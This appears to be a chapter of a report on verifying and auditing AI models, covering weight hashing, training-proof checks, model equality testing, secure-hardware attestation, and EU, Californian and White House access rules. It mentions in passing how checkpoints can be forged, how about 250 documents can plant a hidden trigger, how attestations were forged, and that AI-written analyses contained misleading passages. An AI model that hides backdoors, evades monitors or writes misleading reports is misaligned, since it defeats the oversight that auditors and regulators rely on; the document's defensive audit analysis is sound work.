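An auditor who has good records must still check that they describe the model people use. The simplest tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any size, and nobody has found two different files with the same one. A developer can publish fingerprints of the code, training data and weights on the day a training run ends. If an auditor later receives a dataset with a different fingerprint, the dataset has changed.

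Hashing a model's parameters takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. A computer that hashes a gigabyte per second would finish in about 33 minutes.

Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, but not that the company's servers load that file or that the model was trained on the declared data. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes the fingerprint completely but may hardly affect the model's answers.

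### Checking that the data and code produced the weights

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed that developers save a model's weights at regular intervals during training. A checker can then rerun a few of the stretches between saved versions and see whether each one produces the next version. If there are 1,000 stretches, rerunning ten takes about 1% of the original computation, or $3 million for a run that cost $300 million. Ten stretches chosen at random would have a 40% chance of including a false one if 5% of the stretches were false, but only a 1% chance if a single stretch was false.

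Rerunning the training often doesn't reproduce exactly the same numbers, because different chips round and add slightly differently. If a checker tolerates small differences, a dishonest developer has room to forge the saved versions of the model, and researchers later described several ways to do it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed these differences by controlling the rounding. Their reruns matched exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, but the largest model they tried was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

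Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a check that does not require repeating the training. The developer hands over the data in the order the model saw it, along with the code, settings and saved versions. The check exploits the fact that a network temporarily does a little better on text it has just trained on. For a document z and a saved version of the model, the checker calculates

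memorisation of z = average loss on similar unseen text − loss on z.

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.00. If the declared documents have a loss of 2.95 just after the model supposedly trained on them, they score 0.05. If the developer used other documents in that part of training, the declared ones should score about zero.

Choi and colleagues also describe how a developer can commit in advance to the random choices in training. Without this commitment, a developer could try many sets of random starting weights and keep the one that produced the behaviour it wanted, and the declared data and code would still pass verification.

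Their experiments included a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest current models. The method is much better at detecting false claims about large parts of the data than at finding small additions. A few hundred undeclared documents would barely change the scores, and Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a simple hidden trigger.

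These checks also require the developer to show someone the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues suggested using such proofs for automated decisions, but proofs of training have been extremely slow to generate. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer followed the declared procedure, which might be a bad one.

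### Testing whether two services run the same model

An auditor who has examined one copy of a model may want to know whether customers get the same one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to both the examined copy and the version customers use, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same probability distribution.

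With too few samples, a real difference between two models can be hard to distinguish from chance. If one model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and another 60%, the standard error of that 10-point difference is about 7 points with 100 answers from each, so the difference could easily be chance. With 400 answers from each, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the difference is fairly clear.

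Gao and colleagues combined evidence from many prompts by comparing the text of the answers. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration, such as rounded weights or extra fine-tuning, about 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Customers who relied on the model's name and Meta's documentation would have been misinformed about what those 11 services were running, although the differences were not necessarily harmful.

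Such a test is cheap and needs no cooperation from the service, but it can't prove that two models are the same. A model with a hidden trigger can answer every ordinary prompt exactly like the original. A dishonest company could also recognise the auditor's account and send that account's queries to the approved model.

### Running the audit in secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, containing a fingerprint of the software it loaded. For an audit, the developer supplies the encrypted weights and the auditor supplies the encrypted test questions. Neither sees the other's material, and both receive a signed score tied to those weights and questions.

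In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. Speed need not be a serious obstacle, since Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%.

The signature does not show that the test was a good one, or that customers get the tested weights. Showing the second would also require attestations from the servers that answer customers, covering the system prompt and routing software as well as the weights. Attestations can also be forged. The TEE.fail attack, demonstrated in 2025, did this by intercepting a server's memory traffic with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which remote hackers lack but an AI company under audit may have, since it may own the building the machine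 is in.

### What European regulators may demand

Auditors can use these techniques only with the developer's cooperation or a legal right to demand it. The main rules in Europe and the United States give access to different people.

| Rule | Who gets access | Records | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Documentation and datasets | Only if other checks are not enough |
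| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | On request, as part of an evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | The public, and state officials for some reports | Safety frameworks, summaries of assessments, incident reports | No |
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by each company | Left to the company and the auditor | Left to the company and the auditor |

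The EU's AI Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement, or as safety components of medical devices. Annex IV lists the technical documentation their providers must prepare. This documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the designers wanted the system to optimise, how the software components fit together, where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, but it does not have to include source code.

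Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* reproduces the rules on access. Where they need it for their work, national market surveillance authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. They can see the source code only after a reasoned request, and only if both of these conditions hold:

- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
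- They have exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or those methods have proved insufficient.

This order makes sense for judging a trained network, since its training code reveals so little about its behaviour. It works less well for finding faults in the surrounding software. An authority that tested Claude in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error could easily have seen nothing wrong. It might then have concluded that testing was sufficient, leaving it no grounds to read the code that contained the fault.

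Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, amendments in July postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. The first condition for access to source code refers to requirements that were postponed, so an authority would struggle to satisfy it before December 2027.

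Some high-risk systems also need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. These bodies are the closest thing in the Act to an outside auditor with a right of access. Under Annex VII, a notified body can ask for the trained model itself, including its relevant parameters, if other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which include large language models. Annex XI requires their providers to record the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices, the type and origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act, must also include their evaluation results and describe their adversarial testing and fine-tuning. Providers of many open-source models are exempt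 unless the models are in this category.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July amendments did not postpone these duties. If OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra in the EU, the Commission can therefore ask for details of its architecture, about which outsiders speculated in September. The public might not learn those details, because officials must protect confidential information.

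Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission explains in the recitals to its procedural rules that it may appoint independent experts for this work and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Testing does not have to fail first, so the Commission faces fewer conditions in obtaining a language model's code than a national authority does in obtaining the code of a hiring system.

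MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that a draft of the procedural rules covered source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the final version, in force since 10 August 2026, as covering the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information. A company that refuses a request under Article 91 or 92 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

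The July amendments extended the Commission's powers beyond models to some finished products. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the Commission's AI Office now has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. White & Case says these include certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. *Article 75c* provides for fines when a company gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

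None of these articles lets METR, a university or a newspaper demand a company's records. An independent auditor gets access if the Commission appoints it, if it is a notified body assessing a product, or if the company agrees.

### SB 53 and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise certain concerns about serious danger.

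SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties give companies a reason to tell the truth, which a disclosure score does not. But the law does not require outside audits or give auditors a right to see code or internal records. A false statement will probably come to light only through an employee, an incident or a state investigation.

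The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the controls work. The two-page accord creates no new legal requirements, and the article mentions no guarantee that the auditor will have access to code, training data or records.

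*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the six signatories agreed on in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish. An auditor hired on time may at first have no minimum standards to audit against, because those are due a month later.

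Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. It also does not specify what access auditors must have. A company could hire an auditor by the deadline, show it only written policies and still meet the commitment. OpenAI's November agreements mention source code, but they do not bind the other five companies.

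### Trade secrets and security

Companies withhold code and records mainly to protect their competitive advantage and their security. A rival could save months of work by learning a reward design, a data recipe or an efficient architecture. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a precise description of a monitoring system could help people, or the models themselves, get round it.

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential. They conclude that publication alone can't create justified trust, so someone independent has to read the confidential material. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems.

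To protect company secrets, Brundage and colleagues mainly propose letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This works well against copying, because nobody can memorise billions of weights or a large codebase, and the company can keep the files on its own machines. Ideas are harder to protect, since "Run the middle layers four times" is easy to remember and could be very valuable to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, which would reduce that risk but somewhat restrict auditors' careers.

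They also suggest having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and summarise it for the auditors. METR's experience is a reason for caution. It found misleading passages in its AI-written analyses when it checked them against OpenAI's transcripts, and auditors who received only a summary could not make that check.

Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of each audit report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. This protects secrets while still letting some people outside the audit team see the evidence. Its value depends on who receives the full text. A board may have the same commercial reasons as the executives to play down a bad finding, whereas a regulator could compare the two versions and ask why a passage was removed.

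The law already contains parts of this arrangement. Article 74 requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR agreed to weaker terms in its first review, which let companies remove supporting details without noting the removal in the text.

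Trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold code from the public than from an auditor. X has published training code for its recommender while keeping the live weights private, so a company can disclose code without disclosing weights. OpenAI has agreed that evaluators may receive source code, so it can hardly claim that trade secrets rule out such access altogether. It can still argue in individual assessments that an evaluator does not need a particular file.
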